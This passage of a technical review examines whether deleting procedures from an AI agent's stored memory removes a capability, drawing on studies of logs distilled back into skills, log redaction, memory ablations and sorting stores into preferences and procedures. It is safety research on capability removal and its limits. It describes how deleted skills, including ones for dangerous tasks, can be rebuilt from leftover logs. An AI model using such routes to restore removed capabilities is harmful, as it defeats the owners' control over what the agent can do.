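Written procedures can also help weaker models, as *SkillCommit* showed, but they depend more than code does on the ability of the model reading them. In *Self-Evolving Code-with-Image Reasoning* (2026), text procedures from a frontier model raised the score of a smaller model, Gemma 4 26B, from 27.7% to 40.8%, while procedures Gemma developed for itself raised it to 46.5%. According to the paper, the frontier model's procedures required more programming skill than smaller models had, so some steps failed without any visible error.

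A weak model may also fail to use the programs it has. *SEAR* (2026), a study of robot control, found that models with success rates below 30% rarely reused their saved programs. One of them, DeepSeek-v4-flash, used its library in only 20% of its control programs on one benchmark. But in *The Tool Illusion* (2026), a study of web agents, the weakest model, GPT-5-nano, benefited consistently from tools written by stronger models, while GPT-5-mini gained reliably only from those written by GPT-5. A model's failure to use a program is a weak safeguard, because a user can set up the harness to run the program automatically.

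## Can logs of past work supply the capability that deleted procedures carried?

If the laboratory deletes the repair checklist and the script from its assistant's store but keeps the log of the three-hour repair, the assistant may be able to write both again, because it originally wrote them from that log. The deletion would then only delay the assistant by the time it takes to rewrite them.

A log can raise an agent's success rate in two ways. The agent can read the log while it works on a new task, and the uplift from this is the log's direct value. A model can also first turn the log into a procedure or program, a step called distillation. The uplift from that procedure or program is the log's latent value.

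An experiment can only set a lower bound on a log's latent value, because a better model might distill a better skill from the same log. Testing an agent with its logs in place mostly measures their direct value and may miss their latent value.

### Reading the log as it is

Jiang and colleagues' agents did worse with logs than with skills distilled from the same runs. The length of the logs may be part of the reason. The log of a three-hour repair includes every wrong guess, and an agent using it has to work out which steps mattered while trying to fix something else.

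Lei, Wan and colleagues (2026) found in *SkillEvolBench* that agents can also do better with logs than with the skills made from them. The benchmark has 30 families of related tasks, including code repair, data queries and scheduling. An agent first worked through three tasks in each family, and a model wrote skills from shortened logs of those runs and the scoring program's feedback. The agent then attempted three harder tasks from the same family without changing its store. Averaged over ten models, agents completed 37.6% of the harder tasks with the shortened logs, about 34.7% with nothing stored, and about 32% or 35% with the skills, depending on how often the model revised them.

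The logs' 2.9-point lead over an empty store could be chance, since each model was tested on only 90 of the harder tasks. Lei and colleagues think distillation removed details needed for the later tasks. Making the model save more scripts and reference files with each skill didn't reliably help, because the model often saved the wrong details. If a skill is poor but the laboratory has kept the log, a stronger model can distill the log again later.

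### Distilling many logs into one skill

*Trace2Skill*, by Ni, Liu and colleagues (2026), shows how distillation works when an agent has hundreds of logs. The main experiment used 400 spreadsheet tasks, half for learning and half for testing, and the same model did all the work:

1. The agent attempts the 200 learning tasks, and the harness saves a log of each run and whether it succeeded.
2. Copies of the model each read one log and propose an edit to the skill. If the run failed, the copy can also open the run's files, compare them with the right answer and try out a fix. If it can't explain the failure, it proposes nothing.
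3. The model merges the edits in small groups, then merges the results, until a single edit remains. Its instructions are to keep lessons that recur across runs and drop those that appear only once.
4. The agent attempts the 200 test tasks with the finished skill.

In one case, the model merged 323 edits. The most common lessons included recalculating formulas after writing them and reading back the results, and deleting rows in an order that doesn't corrupt the file. None of these rules depends on a particular spreadsheet.

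Ni and colleagues ran the process from two starting points, a spreadsheet skill published by Anthropic and a draft that the model had written from its own knowledge.

| What the agent had | Success rate, Qwen3.5-122B | Success rate, Qwen3.5-35B |
|---|---|---|
| No skill | 27.7% | 19.0% |
| The model's own draft | 26.2% | 20.2% |
| The draft, improved with logs | 40.2% | 24.5% |
| Anthropic's skill | 48.3% | 9.7% |
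| Anthropic's skill, improved with logs | 69.8% | 29.7% |

The improved draft's result is the most relevant one for anyone who plans to delete procedures, because the agent that produced the logs had never seen Anthropic's skill. With the larger model, the draft provided about 60% of that skill's benefit on tasks that weren't in the logs. With lessons from only the failed runs, the larger model reached 49.0%, slightly more than with Anthropic's skill. But those lessons drew on the right answers, which an ordinary store seldom contains. With only the successful runs, the larger model reached 41.5%.

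The gain also depends on the test. These 200 tasks come from a verified part of the benchmark. On the full benchmark, when the larger model used its own draft, the logs changed its score by −0.6 or +3.5 points, depending on the scoring rule.

Distilled skills can also move between models and tasks. In the most striking case, a skill that the smaller model distilled from spreadsheet logs raised the larger model's success at answering questions about Wikipedia tables from 23.7% to 81.4%, but some other transfers lowered scores. Rebuilding a skill from existing logs can also be quick; distilling the failed runs took about three minutes.

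Real logs often don't record whether the agent succeeded. *Trajectory-Informed Memory Generation for Self-Improving Agent Systems* (Fang, Isahagian and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that can infer this from the agent's own remarks, such as when it notices and corrects an error. The method turns logs into short tips and adds the relevant ones to the prompt. On new tasks in AppWorld, a simulation of everyday apps, the tips raised the share of scenarios that agents completed by up to 14.3 percentage points.

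### Distilling logs into programs

A model can also distill logs into code. *SKILL-DISCO* looks for patterns shared by several successful runs. In one example, an agent opens two drawers, checks a desk and then finds a book on a bed. In another, it checks two shelves and two drawers before it finds a mug. The actions differ, but both runs fit the same loop: go to the next place, open it if possible, look for the object, and take it if it is there.

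To find such loops, a model rewrites each log as a simple program and splits it into parts that each reach one subgoal. It then groups parts that follow the same pattern, writes one general program for each group, and keeps each program only if it works on tasks set aside for testing.

This process produced five programs from runs on 200 of ALFWorld's household chores. On 134 new chores, the programs raised GPT-4o's success rate from 82.0% to 92.4% in one harness and from 96.3% to 99.3% in another, where there was little room to improve. On WebArena's websites, a library of 20 programs raised GPT-4o's success rate from 23.9% to 29.1%.

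Most of the benefit came from comparing logs. The success rate fell to 53.0% when the model wrote skills for each successful run separately, which produced 43 overlapping programs. The agent still completed 97.0% of chores when the model found the shared patterns but left them as text. An agent that keeps many logs of similar jobs therefore holds patterns that are hard to see in any single log.

The method needs successes to learn from, so it can't produce a procedure for a task the agent has never completed. This gives some protection when the dangerous task is far beyond the agent, but much less when the agent succeeds once in fifty attempts, because the store then holds a record of the attempt that worked.

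### What a log leaves out

A log records only what happened. If the laboratory's backup failed because a disk was full, the log shows how to free up space but not what to do when a password has expired. An expert writing the checklist could have covered both. Zhang, Han and colleagues (2026) add in *Workflow-to-Skill* that logs contain accidental steps and may omit rare but safety-critical operations, such as undoing a change that went wrong.

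Their own method is designed to preserve those operations. In tests on 70 skills, the rebuilt skills reproduced the original behavior 10.5% more consistently than skills rebuilt by simpler methods. But the experimenters had collected ten logs for every path through each procedure, including the unusual ones, while a real store may have hundreds of logs of the common path and none of the rare ones.

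For a dangerous task, these gaps could make a rebuilt procedure less reliable without making it harmless. Someone who rebuilds an attack from logs needs the steps that worked and may not care about the missing precautions.

### How much of a deleted skill survives in the logs

The assistant may have followed the checklist dozens of times before the laboratory deletes it, and the log of each run shows the procedure in use. *REDACT* (Xu, He and Fung, 2026) measures how much of a skill's benefit agents can recover from such logs. The paper addresses companies that publish their agents' logs but want to keep the skills secret. Its measurement applies equally to an owner who deletes the skills and keeps the logs.

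The benchmark has 75 long tasks in seven fields, including chemistry, finance and engineering, and 154 skills written for them. An agent with the skills produced the logs. Six models, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.2-Codex and Gemini 3 Pro, then attempted the same tasks five times each without the original skills. They reused the logs in three ways. In the first, a single model distilled the logs into a skill. In the second, one model looked for recurring steps and mistakes in the logs while another revised the skill over several rounds. In the third, software found the most relevant logs and put them in the prompt as examples. This third method comes closest to measuring the direct value of the logs.

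Each task has a series of checks, and the step-level score is the average share of them that an agent passes.

| What the agent had | Step-level score | Runs that fully succeeded | Share of the original skill's benefit (step-level) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No skill | 68.0 | 45.2% | 0% |
| Original skill | 76.5 | 58.1% | 100% |
| Skill distilled by one model | 73.5 | 53.9% | 65% |
| Skill distilled and revised by several models | 73.7 | 52.0% | 67% |
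| Relevant logs in the prompt | 71.8 | 50.1% | 45% |

The last column compares the gain from the logs with the gain from the original skill. For the skill that one model distilled, the sum is:

(73.5 − 68.0) / (76.5 − 68.0) = 5.5 / 8.5 = 65%

Deleting the skills but keeping the full logs would therefore have removed only 33 to 55% of the benefit, depending on how the agent used the logs. It would have removed even less of it on the 17 hardest tasks, where the original skills helped most. On those tasks, the skills that several models had distilled and revised recovered 10.5 of the 12.2 points, or 86%.

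Keeping fewer logs reduces the capability an agent can recover from them, but doesn't eliminate it. In a separate test with Claude Opus 4.6, the agent recovered about 17% of the original skill's benefit with one retrieved log and about 47% with eight.

All of these figures come from agents that attempted the same tasks the logs recorded. Xu and colleagues told the distilling models to write reusable procedures and leave out final answers, but a log of the same task is still much more useful than a log of a related one. The results therefore apply most directly to an agent repeating a job it has done before. The spreadsheet experiment suggests that part of the benefit carries over to new tasks, but it used different logs and skills, so we can't infer from it how much would carry over here.

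Some of the recovered benefit may also come from copies of the deleted procedures in the logs. In the paper's worked example, about the warming of a lake, the agent opens the skill files during the run and the log records what it reads. The same can happen in any harness that logs the text a model loads. If the laboratory's assistant opened its checklist during each repair, each repair log would still contain a copy after the checklist file was deleted.

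### Skills inferred from ordinary runs

People outside the laboratory may also have records of the agent's work, because an agent's interface usually shows the commands it runs and what they return, and the user can save them. In *Agent Skills Matter*, Geng, He and colleagues (2026) tested whether someone could infer a skill from such records of ordinary requests, without seeing the skill file or knowing which runs had succeeded.

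Across five kinds of task and six pairings of model and harness, the skills inferred from records of the agent's work raised success rates by an average of 6.9 points, compared with about 9.0 for the original skills. A skill that a model wrote from a one-paragraph description of the task added 3.3 points, so the records account for roughly half of the 6.9-point gain.

In tests with GPT-5.4-mini, the inferred skills covered only about a fifth of the original skills' specific instructions. Since a quite different text can provide much of the same benefit, searching a store for copies of a deleted procedure would be a poor way to check that the capability is gone.

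### Redacting the logs

Erasing a technique from both the logs and the notes can work, as it did when Cloos and colleagues removed the block-making trick from an agent's files. But if the assistant damages the backups, the laboratory will want a record of what it did. Redaction is meant to keep that record while removing the details that would let an agent repeat the work.

In Xu and colleagues' method, a language model reads the task and the skill that needs protecting, then lists the formulas, thresholds, tool choices, checks and other details that make the skill useful. A person removes duplicates from the list. A model then rewrites the log, replacing each listed detail with a general description but keeping the order of events, the evidence of which tools the agent used, and the final answer. In the lake example, the full log names the statistical test and contains the start of the analysis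 script. In the redacted log, the agent still creates and runs a script, but a short placeholder replaces its contents.

When agents reused the redacted logs, the gain disappeared. The step-level scores fell from 73.5, 73.7 and 71.8 to 67.5, 66.3 and 65.5, all below the 68.0 scored by agents with no skill. Because the tasks and methods of reuse were the same, the earlier advantage with full logs must have come mainly from the details that the redaction removed.

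The redacted logs kept 91 to 97% of the final answers, tool names and other evidence that Xu and colleagues counted as necessary for an audit. Two reviewers found the logs less useful than those figures suggest, giving 50 of them an average of 6.5 out of 10 for audit use. On their scale, 7 or 8 meant that the main workflow was clear but some details were missing, and 5 or 6 meant that a reader could roughly follow the agent but couldn't locate specific errors. For example, a redacted log may show that the assistant changed the backup settings but not which wrong value it entered.

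Xu and colleagues also insert actions the agent never took, such as checking the Python version, into some redacted logs. These act as a watermark that helps the owner recognize models trained on the logs. A laboratory that keeps logs for its own audits should skip this step because it makes the record false.

The biggest limitation is that the redactor had the original skill to work from. When Xu and colleagues had a model rewrite the logs without giving it the list of key details, much of the capability remained. With Claude Opus 4.6, a skill that one model distilled from the full logs recovered 77% of the original benefit, and one distilled from these generic rewrites recovered 52%. When agents retrieved the logs instead, generic rewriting cut the recovered benefit from 28% to 2% on the step-level score. Yet the share of runs that fully succeeded rose from 53.3% to 57.9%, so that apparent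 protection is doubtful.

The laboratory should therefore redact its logs before it deletes the checklist, so that it can use the checklist as a guide. Redaction is harder if the assistant worked out a procedure itself and never wrote it down. The laboratory could first have a strong model distill the logs into a skill and use that as the guide, but Xu and colleagues didn't test this.

Redaction may not have to remove the whole skill. *How Feedback-Free Self-Evolution Reshapes Agent Skills* (2026) tested deleting about a quarter of the text from each SkillsBench skill. Pass rates fell by 4.6 points on average when the deleted instructions were ones the model hadn't produced in ten attempts at writing the skill itself. They rose by 0.6 points when the same number of words was deleted from instructions the model had produced at least once. A redactor could therefore focus on instructions the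 agent wouldn't think of unprompted and leave the rest readable for auditors.

Even after careful redaction, the logs still contained 29.4% of the key details, though this was too little to help the agents in these tests. The missing details may also survive elsewhere in a store. *OBLIVION* (Shan, Qian and colleagues, 2026) shows that an agent can rebuild a removed skill from leftover transcripts, archives and memory entries, although its cases were designed to make this possible.

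Experiments with facts show that such leftovers are easy to miss. In *MemCut* (2026), deleting the message that disclosed a secret and the records derived from it lowered the assistant's accuracy on questions about such secrets by 12 to 50 percentage points. But 85 to 99% of the secrets were still recoverable from other stored records, even though the deletion seemed to have worked.

Redacted logs are a possible compromise between keeping every log in full and keeping none, but an agent's failure with the redacted logs isn't enough to show that the redaction worked. An evaluator should also have the strongest available model distill what remains in the store into a skill, then test an agent that has that skill. If the laboratory's assistant can't repair the backups from its redacted logs but can with a checklist that a better model wrote from them, the redaction has removed the logs' direct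 value but not their latent value.

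## Which kind of stored state matters most when one agent has several?

The uplifts given so far can't be used to rank the kinds of stored state, because they come from different experiments. Curated skills added 16.6 points on SkillsBench and developers' context files added 2.4 on programming tasks, but the tasks, models and harnesses all differed. A fair comparison needs an ablation, in which an experimenter takes one agent that holds several kinds of state and switches each kind on or off while changing nothing else.

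In the few ablations that compare kinds of stored state within one agent, which kind matters most depends on what the agent is doing. Stored facts and procedures both help agents complete tasks, and no study clearly shows that one helps more. A stored user profile matters most when the agent makes choices for that user, and a word-for-word record does when it has to recall old conversations.

### Notes and skills in a traffic simulator

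*SimSkill* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested every combination of two kinds of stored state, factual notes and skills. Its agent, also called SimSkill, works with SUMO, an open-source program for simulating road traffic. Running mainly on Claude Opus 5, the agent spent about 80 hours setting itself tasks, attempting them and writing down what it learned, and ended up with 153 pages of notes and 150 skills. It also kept logs, but the harness doesn't normally load them for later tasks, so the experiment didn't measure their direct value.

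The researchers then froze the store and had two other models attempt 40 new tasks with the notes, the skills, both or neither. A separate session of Claude Opus 5 reran the simulations and judged whether each task was complete.

| Tasks completed, out of 40 | Without skills | With skills | Gain from skills |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, without notes | 34 | 37 | 3 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, with notes | 35 | 38 | 3 |
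| Qwen3.7-Max, without notes | 16 | 20 | 4 |
| Qwen3.7-Max, with notes | 19 | 23 | 4 |

For each model, the skills add the same number of tasks whether or not the agent also has the notes. The notes likewise add one task for DeepSeek and three for Qwen, with or without the skills. Effects that simply add up like this are additive, and a single sum tests for it:

interaction = both − skills only − notes only + neither

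For DeepSeek the sum is 38 − 37 − 35 + 34 = 0, and for Qwen it is 23 − 20 − 19 + 16 = 0. The sum is positive when two items work only together and negative when they do the same job. The laboratory's overlapping checklist and script, for example, give 90 − 90 − 90 + 20 = −70 points.

The estimated interaction is exactly zero, but that estimate is imprecise. If the four Qwen results came from separate samples of tasks, its 95% margin of error would be about 12 tasks either way. All four used the same 40 tasks, which should narrow that margin, but probably not enough to rule out a moderate overlap.

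The data also fit a different rule, in which each store independently lets the agent complete a share of the tasks it would otherwise fail. Qwen failed 24 tasks with neither store, 21 with the notes and 20 with the skills. Under this rule, it should fail 24 × (21/24) × (20/24) = 17.5 tasks with both and complete 22.5, which is half a task from the actual result.

The skills lead the notes by two tasks for DeepSeek and one for Qwen, so this gap is just as uncertain. Part of it may come from facts, because each skill file also lists assumptions and known failure modes, which stay in the store when the notes are removed.

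Net counts also don't show how many tasks an agent fails because of a store. One extra success could mean that the store helped the agent complete one more task, or that it helped with five and caused failures on four. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes an experiment by Tank and Nama, with nearly 6,000 runs, in which the best skills did better than the others mainly because they caused fewer such failures.

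The two stores did seem to reinforce each other in lowering cost, at least for DeepSeek. Its median task cost $0.78 with both, $1.41 with only the skills and $1.31 with only the notes. With both, it also finished in less than half the time. Qwen was slower and more expensive with both than with either alone. A third model, GLM-5.2, completed one fewer task with the whole SimSkill system than in plain Claude Code.

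### An agent that needed everything

*Can LLM Agents Learn to Test?* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) found a very different pattern in an agent that tests Android apps. The agent stores notes on the apps' pages and buttons, procedures for problems such as an unexpected pop-up, and logs of its earlier routes through an app. The researchers hid one kind of state at a time and ran four tasks three times each.

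| What the agent could read | Runs passed, out of 12 |
|---|---|
| Everything | 12 |
| Everything except logs | 6 |
| Everything except notes | 0 |
| Everything except procedures | 0 |
| Nothing stored | 0 |

The agent lost 6 runs when its logs were hidden and 12 when either its notes or its procedures were hidden. These losses total 30 runs, although the whole store added only 12. According to the paper, every task had at least one screen where the agent had to confirm that it had reached the right page and recover if something went wrong. It needed notes to confirm the page and procedures to recover, so it failed without either one. The experiment therefore can't rank notes against procedures. Logs mattered less because the agent could manage the simpler tasks without a remembered route.

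Twelve runs of four tasks are also weaker evidence than twelve different tasks. The paper's statistical test gives a probability of about 0.0005 that chance alone would produce the zeros, but it treats all 12 runs as independent. If each task is counted once, chance alone would make all four results go in the same direction one time in eight. Liu, Guo and colleagues write that the results don't establish that an agent needs three separate stores.

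A stronger reason for caution is that a simpler agent with no memory also passed all 12 runs by examining the live screen more closely. It averaged 6 screenshots per run instead of 3.5, and took 47 seconds instead of 42. On the same tasks, stored state therefore raised the pass rate by 100 points in one harness but could not raise it in another.

### Images, scripts and places in Minecraft

Logs mattered more in an agent that had to find its way around. In *Multimodal Filesystem Memory for Long-Horizon Embodied Agents*, Su, Li and colleagues (2026) built a file store for an agent that plays Minecraft from what it sees on the screen. The harness logs every step with its image and indexes the logs for search, while the agent writes the facts, procedures and plans itself. The researchers used 10 milestones to score mining a diamond from scratch and 24 to score progress toward the Ender Dragon.

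| GPT-5.6-Sol, average of three runs | Diamond (of 10) | Dragon (of 24) |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 9.7 | 10.7 |
| Without stored images | 8.0 | 8.3 |
| Without the index | 8.7 | 8.7 |
| Without the agent's procedures | 8.7 | 9.0 |
| No persistent memory | 4.0 | 6.0 |

Removing the images lowered the agent's results the most, probably because they hold details that the agent's descriptions leave out. In one run, the agent had noted a sheep on a hillside. Before going back for food, it enlarged the stored image and found that the animal was a wolf. But the differences between the three removals were only about as large as the variation between runs of the same setup, which was typically 0.6 to 1 milestone.

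With the stronger GPT-6-Astra, the full system reached all 10 diamond milestones and 16 of the dragon milestones. The dragon score fell to 9.7 without images, 9.3 without the index, and 9.0 when the agent could no longer consolidate its experience into facts, procedures and plans. Each removal lowered the score by six to seven milestones, although the entire memory had added only 9.7 over an agent with none. As with the app tester, the parts depended on each other too much for their separate losses to be added together.

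None of these ablations removes only the agent's facts, but another experiment shows the effect of a single fact. New agents inherited none, some or all of the memory of an agent that had already explored the same world, then had to find and mine iron, diamond or gold. One of 12 succeeded with no inherited memory, and 11 of 12 succeeded with all of it. Agents whose inherited memory stopped before the earlier agent had found the ore did no better than those with none. The ore's location accounted for the difference, much as the block-making rule did in the island erasures.

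Su and colleagues also gave agents scripts that an earlier agent had written. On three new tasks, the scripts cut the average number of steps by 30%, 26% and 7%, but every run succeeded with or without them. So the location determined whether agents succeeded, while the scripts only saved them time. However, the two experiments used different tasks, and in the longer runs agents reached fewer milestones when they lost procedures.

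### The ranking changes with the measure

For a personal assistant, stored details about the user matter most, at least when the test is how well the assistant suits the user. In *HGP*, Zhou, Han and colleagues (2026) divided an assistant's store into three parts: the user's profile and other facts, such as an allergy to ibuprofen; past events; and rules, such as checking the risk of bleeding when someone combines certain painkillers. The assistant then had to pick the candidate reply that best suited the user and, as a separate task, write its own reply.

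| What the assistant could use | Choosing a reply | Writing a reply |
|---|---|---|
| Full store | 35.58 | 7.46 |
| Without profile and facts | 25.71 | 7.23 |
| Without past events | 28.83 | 7.09 |
| Without procedures | 33.10 | 7.31 |
| No history at all | 20.34 | 7.31 |

For choosing, removing the profile and facts lowered performance by 9.87 points, while removing procedures lowered it by only 2.48. For writing, past events mattered most, but the differences were tiny, and the full store did better than no history by only 0.15.

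The choosing score, like other personalization scores, doesn't measure general ability. The whole 9.87 points also can't be attributed to preferences, because the same store holds other facts.

The order of importance is different again in a test of recall. In *RecMem*, Dai, Deng and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4.1-mini answer questions about long conversations. It scored 81.10 with the full store, 79.94 without summaries of past episodes, 70.58 without extracted facts and 51.88 without the word-for-word conversations. The word-for-word conversations therefore seem to matter most, followed by facts, which matter far more than episode summaries.

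The summaries and the word-for-word record are both logs, so logs rank as either the least or the most important kind of state, depending on which of the two the experimenter removes. Much of the gap between them comes from the design of Dai and colleagues' software, which saves computing by extracting summaries and facts only when a topic keeps coming up. A detail mentioned once may therefore survive only in the original conversation. The model scored 84.18 with the whole conversation in its input, higher than with the full store.

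Logs do well on recall tests because they contain the answers, but they can be much less useful for new work. *REM* (2026) found that raw logs didn't raise agents' success rate on programming tasks, even when the experimenters supplied the right log. The agents used only about a quarter of the names and other identifiers in a raw log. Reorganizing the same experience by phase of work did help, although the strongest agents did worse with memory that helped mid-level ones.

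### Why the studies are hard to combine

The same label for a kind of memory can mean opposite things. In *BrainMem*, Ma, Hu and colleagues (2026) added kinds of memory one at a time to a GPT-4o agent that did simulated household tasks. Its success rate rose from 64% to 68% with a short-term record of the current task, to 70% with "episodic" memory and to 76% with "semantic" memory. Adding a feedback mechanism then raised it to 82%.

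The result seems to match *HGP*'s finding that semantic memory matters most, but the two papers use the term differently. In *HGP* it is mainly the user's profile, while in *BrainMem* it consists of guidelines distilled from past successes and failures, which are closer to learned procedures. *BrainMem*'s episodic memory also includes factual notes, in the form of a map of which objects are in which rooms.

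The order in which Ma and colleagues added the kinds of state affects how much credit each one gets. Adding episodic memory before the guidelines raised the score by two points. Removing only episodic memory's record of past actions from the finished system lowered it by four. The test had 50 tasks, so these changes amount to one task and two tasks, and chance could also explain the difference.

A kind of stored state can look harmful when it is the only kind an agent has. Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *AdMem*, tested Claude Haiku 4.5 on 20 text adventure games. The agent completed 40% of them with no memory and 20% with procedures alone, which in this system are comments on single past actions. With the full system, which added facts, past events and planning tools, it completed 45%, and 60% by its third pass through the same games. Repeated passes with procedures alone raised completion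 only to 30%. The drop from 40% to 20% is a difference of four games, and the agent's average progress through the games was slightly higher with procedures than without.

No study so far seems to have tested all five kinds separately on one set of tasks. *Memory Transfer Learning* (2026) comes fairly close. It turns the same programming runs into four forms of memory, including workflows, summaries and general insights, but all four store experience and none covers user preferences. *SimSkill* puts procedures and code in one store, and *HGP* does the same with preferences and facts.

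The table below therefore combines these ablations with the separate experiments on each kind of state. It lists typical effects but doesn't rank them, because the figures come from different tasks and scales.

| Kind | Typical effect | Strongest evidence | Main exception |
|---|---|---|---|
| User preference | Little or no gain on tasks with a right answer; a large gain when success means suiting one person | Profiles lowered accuracy by 3.4 points in *PrefDisco*; removing profile and facts cost 9.87 points on choosing in *HGP* | Tasks such as manipulation, where the user's details may be what the agent lacks |
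| Factual note | Little gain if the agent can easily find the fact; sometimes decisive if it can't | Erasing one technique on the island cut an agent's towers from six to two; inherited memory raised ore-finding from 1 in 12 to 11 in 12 for Su and colleagues | False or outdated notes, which can leave an agent worse off than having none |
| Log | A modest direct gain on new tasks and a large one on recall; can also supply much of a deleted skill | Full logs recovered 45 to 67% of a skill's benefit in *REDACT*, on the same tasks | Programming tasks in *REM*, where even the right raw log didn't help |
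| Learned procedure | Often a substantial gain when it comes from experts or from successful work | Skills, some of which included scripts, added 16.6 points on average in SkillsBench | Procedures that an agent writes before trying the task, which lowered success by 8.1 to 11.5 points |
| Reusable code | A small gain over tested text on short tasks; a larger one on long or repeated work and for weaker models | On long web tasks, agents reached 80% of checkpoints with programs, 59% with text and 41% with neither | Changes in the environment that stop a program from working |

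## Can a store be sorted so that capability goes and preferences stay?

The experimenters had already separated the kinds of stored state that they compared in the ablations. Someone who wants to delete an agent's procedures and keep its preferences has to separate them first, often in files where the two share a page or even a sentence. They can sort items by place (the file or database that holds the item), by content (what its text means), or by effect (what the agent can no longer do without it). Each method takes more work than the one before it and is closer to what matters for safety.

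### By place

If an agent writes each kind of item to a separate store, the owner can remove a whole kind by emptying one folder or having the harness stop loading it. Several designs already separate items this way. *ENGRAM* (2025) describes a conversational agent with one store for events, one for facts and preferences, and one for instructions and workflows. The survey by Huang and colleagues describes finer divisions, with a core store for the user's profile, separate stores for events, facts and procedures, and a store for credentials with strict access controls.

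Separate stores also make it possible to limit each kind of state separately. In *OpenKAGE* (2026), where agents explore an open world, the system caps the number of items from each memory category that it adds to the model's input. It leaves out items without a category, but the agent can still find them by searching. Setting the cap for procedures to zero could keep them from the model, as long as the cap also applied to searches.

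Storing preferences separately may even improve personalization. In *Memory as Middleware for Self-Improving AI Agents*, Jayaram, Isahagian and colleagues (2026) at IBM Research point out that when preferences and tool logs share an index, a week of detailed logs can stop the agent from finding a short preference that is still stored there.

Sorting a store by location works only to the extent that each location holds one kind of content. OpenClaw, a widely used personal agent, has a folder for skills, a file for its owner's profile and another for operating rules. But *Your Agent, Their Asset* (Wang, Tu and colleagues, 2026) describes OpenClaw's main memory file as holding learned facts, the owner's preferences and behavioral patterns together. Deleting that file would erase preferences, while keeping it could preserve a fact as decisive as the island's block-making rule. A model may also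 put content in the wrong place, and Chen and colleagues note that harmless content can become critical once it turns into a workflow rule or part of a skill.

An owner could guard the boundaries by approving every change. Wang and colleagues tested a version of this by telling four models to wait for the owner's approval before changing their memory, profile and rule files. The agents saved every legitimate update, such as a contact's details, without the instruction, but only 0.5% to 13.2% of them with it, depending on the model. The owner could still approve the rest, but would have to review each one.

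### By content

The context files that developers write for coding agents can mix different kinds of content in a single file. For *Agent READMEs*, Chatlatanagulchai, Li and colleagues (2025) collected 2,303 of these files and labeled a sample of 332 by hand, using 16 content types. The table lists the eight most common types and two rarer ones. The study doesn't divide content into preferences, facts and procedures, so the last column only roughly matches its types to those categories.

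| Type of content | Share of files | Closest kinds of stored item |
|---|---|---|
| Testing | 75.9% | Learned procedure, factual note |
| Implementation details, including code style | 70.8% | User preference, learned procedure |
| Architecture | 68.1% | Factual note |
| Development process, such as rules for submitting changes | 65.1% | User preference, learned procedure |
| Building and running the software | 63.0% | Factual note, learned procedure |
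| System overview | 59.0% | Factual note |
| Maintenance | 44.6% | User preference, learned procedure |
| Configuration and environment | 38.9% | Factual note, learned procedure |
| The agent's role and desired behavior | 24.1% | User preference |
| Security | 14.8% | Factual note, learned procedure |

The average file contained about six of the 16 types. Keeping or deleting whole files will therefore nearly always remove something useful or keep something that should have been removed, so a sorter has to label sections or sentences.

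Even whole files were hard to label consistently. Two people working separately agreed on 80.3% of the labels, and a third settled the disputes. GPT-5 then found 86% of the final labels, and 73% of the labels it assigned were right. It did best on concrete content, recognizing testing instructions in 96% of the files that had them, but the development process in only 76% and maintenance in 50%. A filter built on its labels would have missed these topics in the remaining files. GPT-5 dates from 2025, and newer models may do better.

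Wen, Xu and colleagues (2026) measured labeling on shorter texts in *Memory Type Varies*. GPT-5.2 labeled 6,000 dialogues according to whether they contained events, personal information (including preferences), general knowledge or none of these, and people checked a fifth of the labels. Four general-purpose models given a written prompt made the right decision 71.9 to 83.6% of the time, averaged over the three types. A small model trained on the dataset reached 92.1%. It was right 98.8% of the time on events but only 82.7% on personal information, where GPT-4o-mini reached 87.2%. For an owner who wants to keep preferences, an error on personal information means losing a preference or keeping something else by mistake.

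These figures don't cover the distinction an owner needs most, between a preference and a procedure. Wen and colleagues leave out procedural memory because, following the psychology of human memory, they treat it as knowledge that people can't put into words. That definition fits knowing how to ride a bicycle, but not an agent's written procedures. No one seems to have measured how reliably a classifier can separate stored preferences from stored procedures.

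### Items that are both preference and procedure

Suppose one of the laboratory's programmers tells the assistant, "Always run the tests, then rebuild the index before committing." (Committing a change records it in the project's history.) This is a preference, because another programmer might want something else. It is also a procedure, because it gives steps in order. Real context files contain many such lines. The *Agent READMEs* sample includes an instruction to run tests before committing and a list of three commands to run before sharing a change with colleagues.

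A classifier can give such an item two labels. *Jev-Mem* (2026) does this by using four separate yes-or-no questions to check whether each new observation describes an event, a fact, a procedure or a preference. A habitual choice counts as a preference, so the programmer's instruction could well be labeled both a procedure and a preference. Items with several labels are common. Wen and colleagues' reported shares imply that between 14% and 29% of their dialogues have more than one.

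The item is both a procedure and a preference, so labeling it accurately doesn't tell the owner whether to keep it. If the owner deletes everything labeled as a procedure, the programmer has to repeat the instruction in every session, but almost any procedure can stay if the owner keeps everything labeled as a preference, as long as it is worded as a description of how somebody likes things done.

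Labeling by keyword can miss the procedure. In *Caching for the Future* (2026), a language model labels each memory and estimates how long it will stay useful. When the model is unavailable, the software looks for keywords instead. If a memory contains a word such as "steps" or "workflow", the software labels it a procedure and gives it a useful life of 10 days. The programmer's instruction contains none of the keywords, so on its own it would count as a fact and get 45 days.

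The owner could also split the programmer's instruction into a preference ("wants every change tested before a commit") and a procedure ("rebuild the index after the tests"), then delete the procedure. *QUMem* (2026) does something similar with whole episodes, calling a model three times to extract the user's experiences, preferences and more general insights into separate stores.

How much capability this removes depends on the project. If the software works without a fresh index, the deletion inconveniences the programmer but doesn't reduce what the agent can do. If the software breaks without it and the agent wouldn't think to rebuild it, the deleted half carried capability. The remaining half may carry some too, since a strong model that knows the programmer wants the tests run can work out how to run them. Even an item that looks like a pure preference can affect what the agent can do.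 Jayaram and colleagues give "always target Java 11" as an example of a preference, but on a server that runs only Java 11, that instruction could determine whether the agent's program starts.

### By effect

An owner who can't tell from an item's text whether it carries capability can remove the item and test the agent, as Cloos and colleagues did when they erased the block-making technique. But sorting a whole store this way is slow.

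Each erasure took 20 one-hour runs, five for each goal, and the unedited agent took another 20. Testing all 303 pages and skills in the store of SimSkill, the traffic-simulation agent, the same way would take about 6,000 hours. The runs can be done in parallel, so the main obstacle is the cost of computing.

With five runs per goal, a tester can also detect only large effects. If an item raises a success rate from 40% to 50%, the tester needs almost 400 runs with it and almost 400 without it to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% threshold. An item that matters only on a task outside the test will look harmless however many runs the tester makes.

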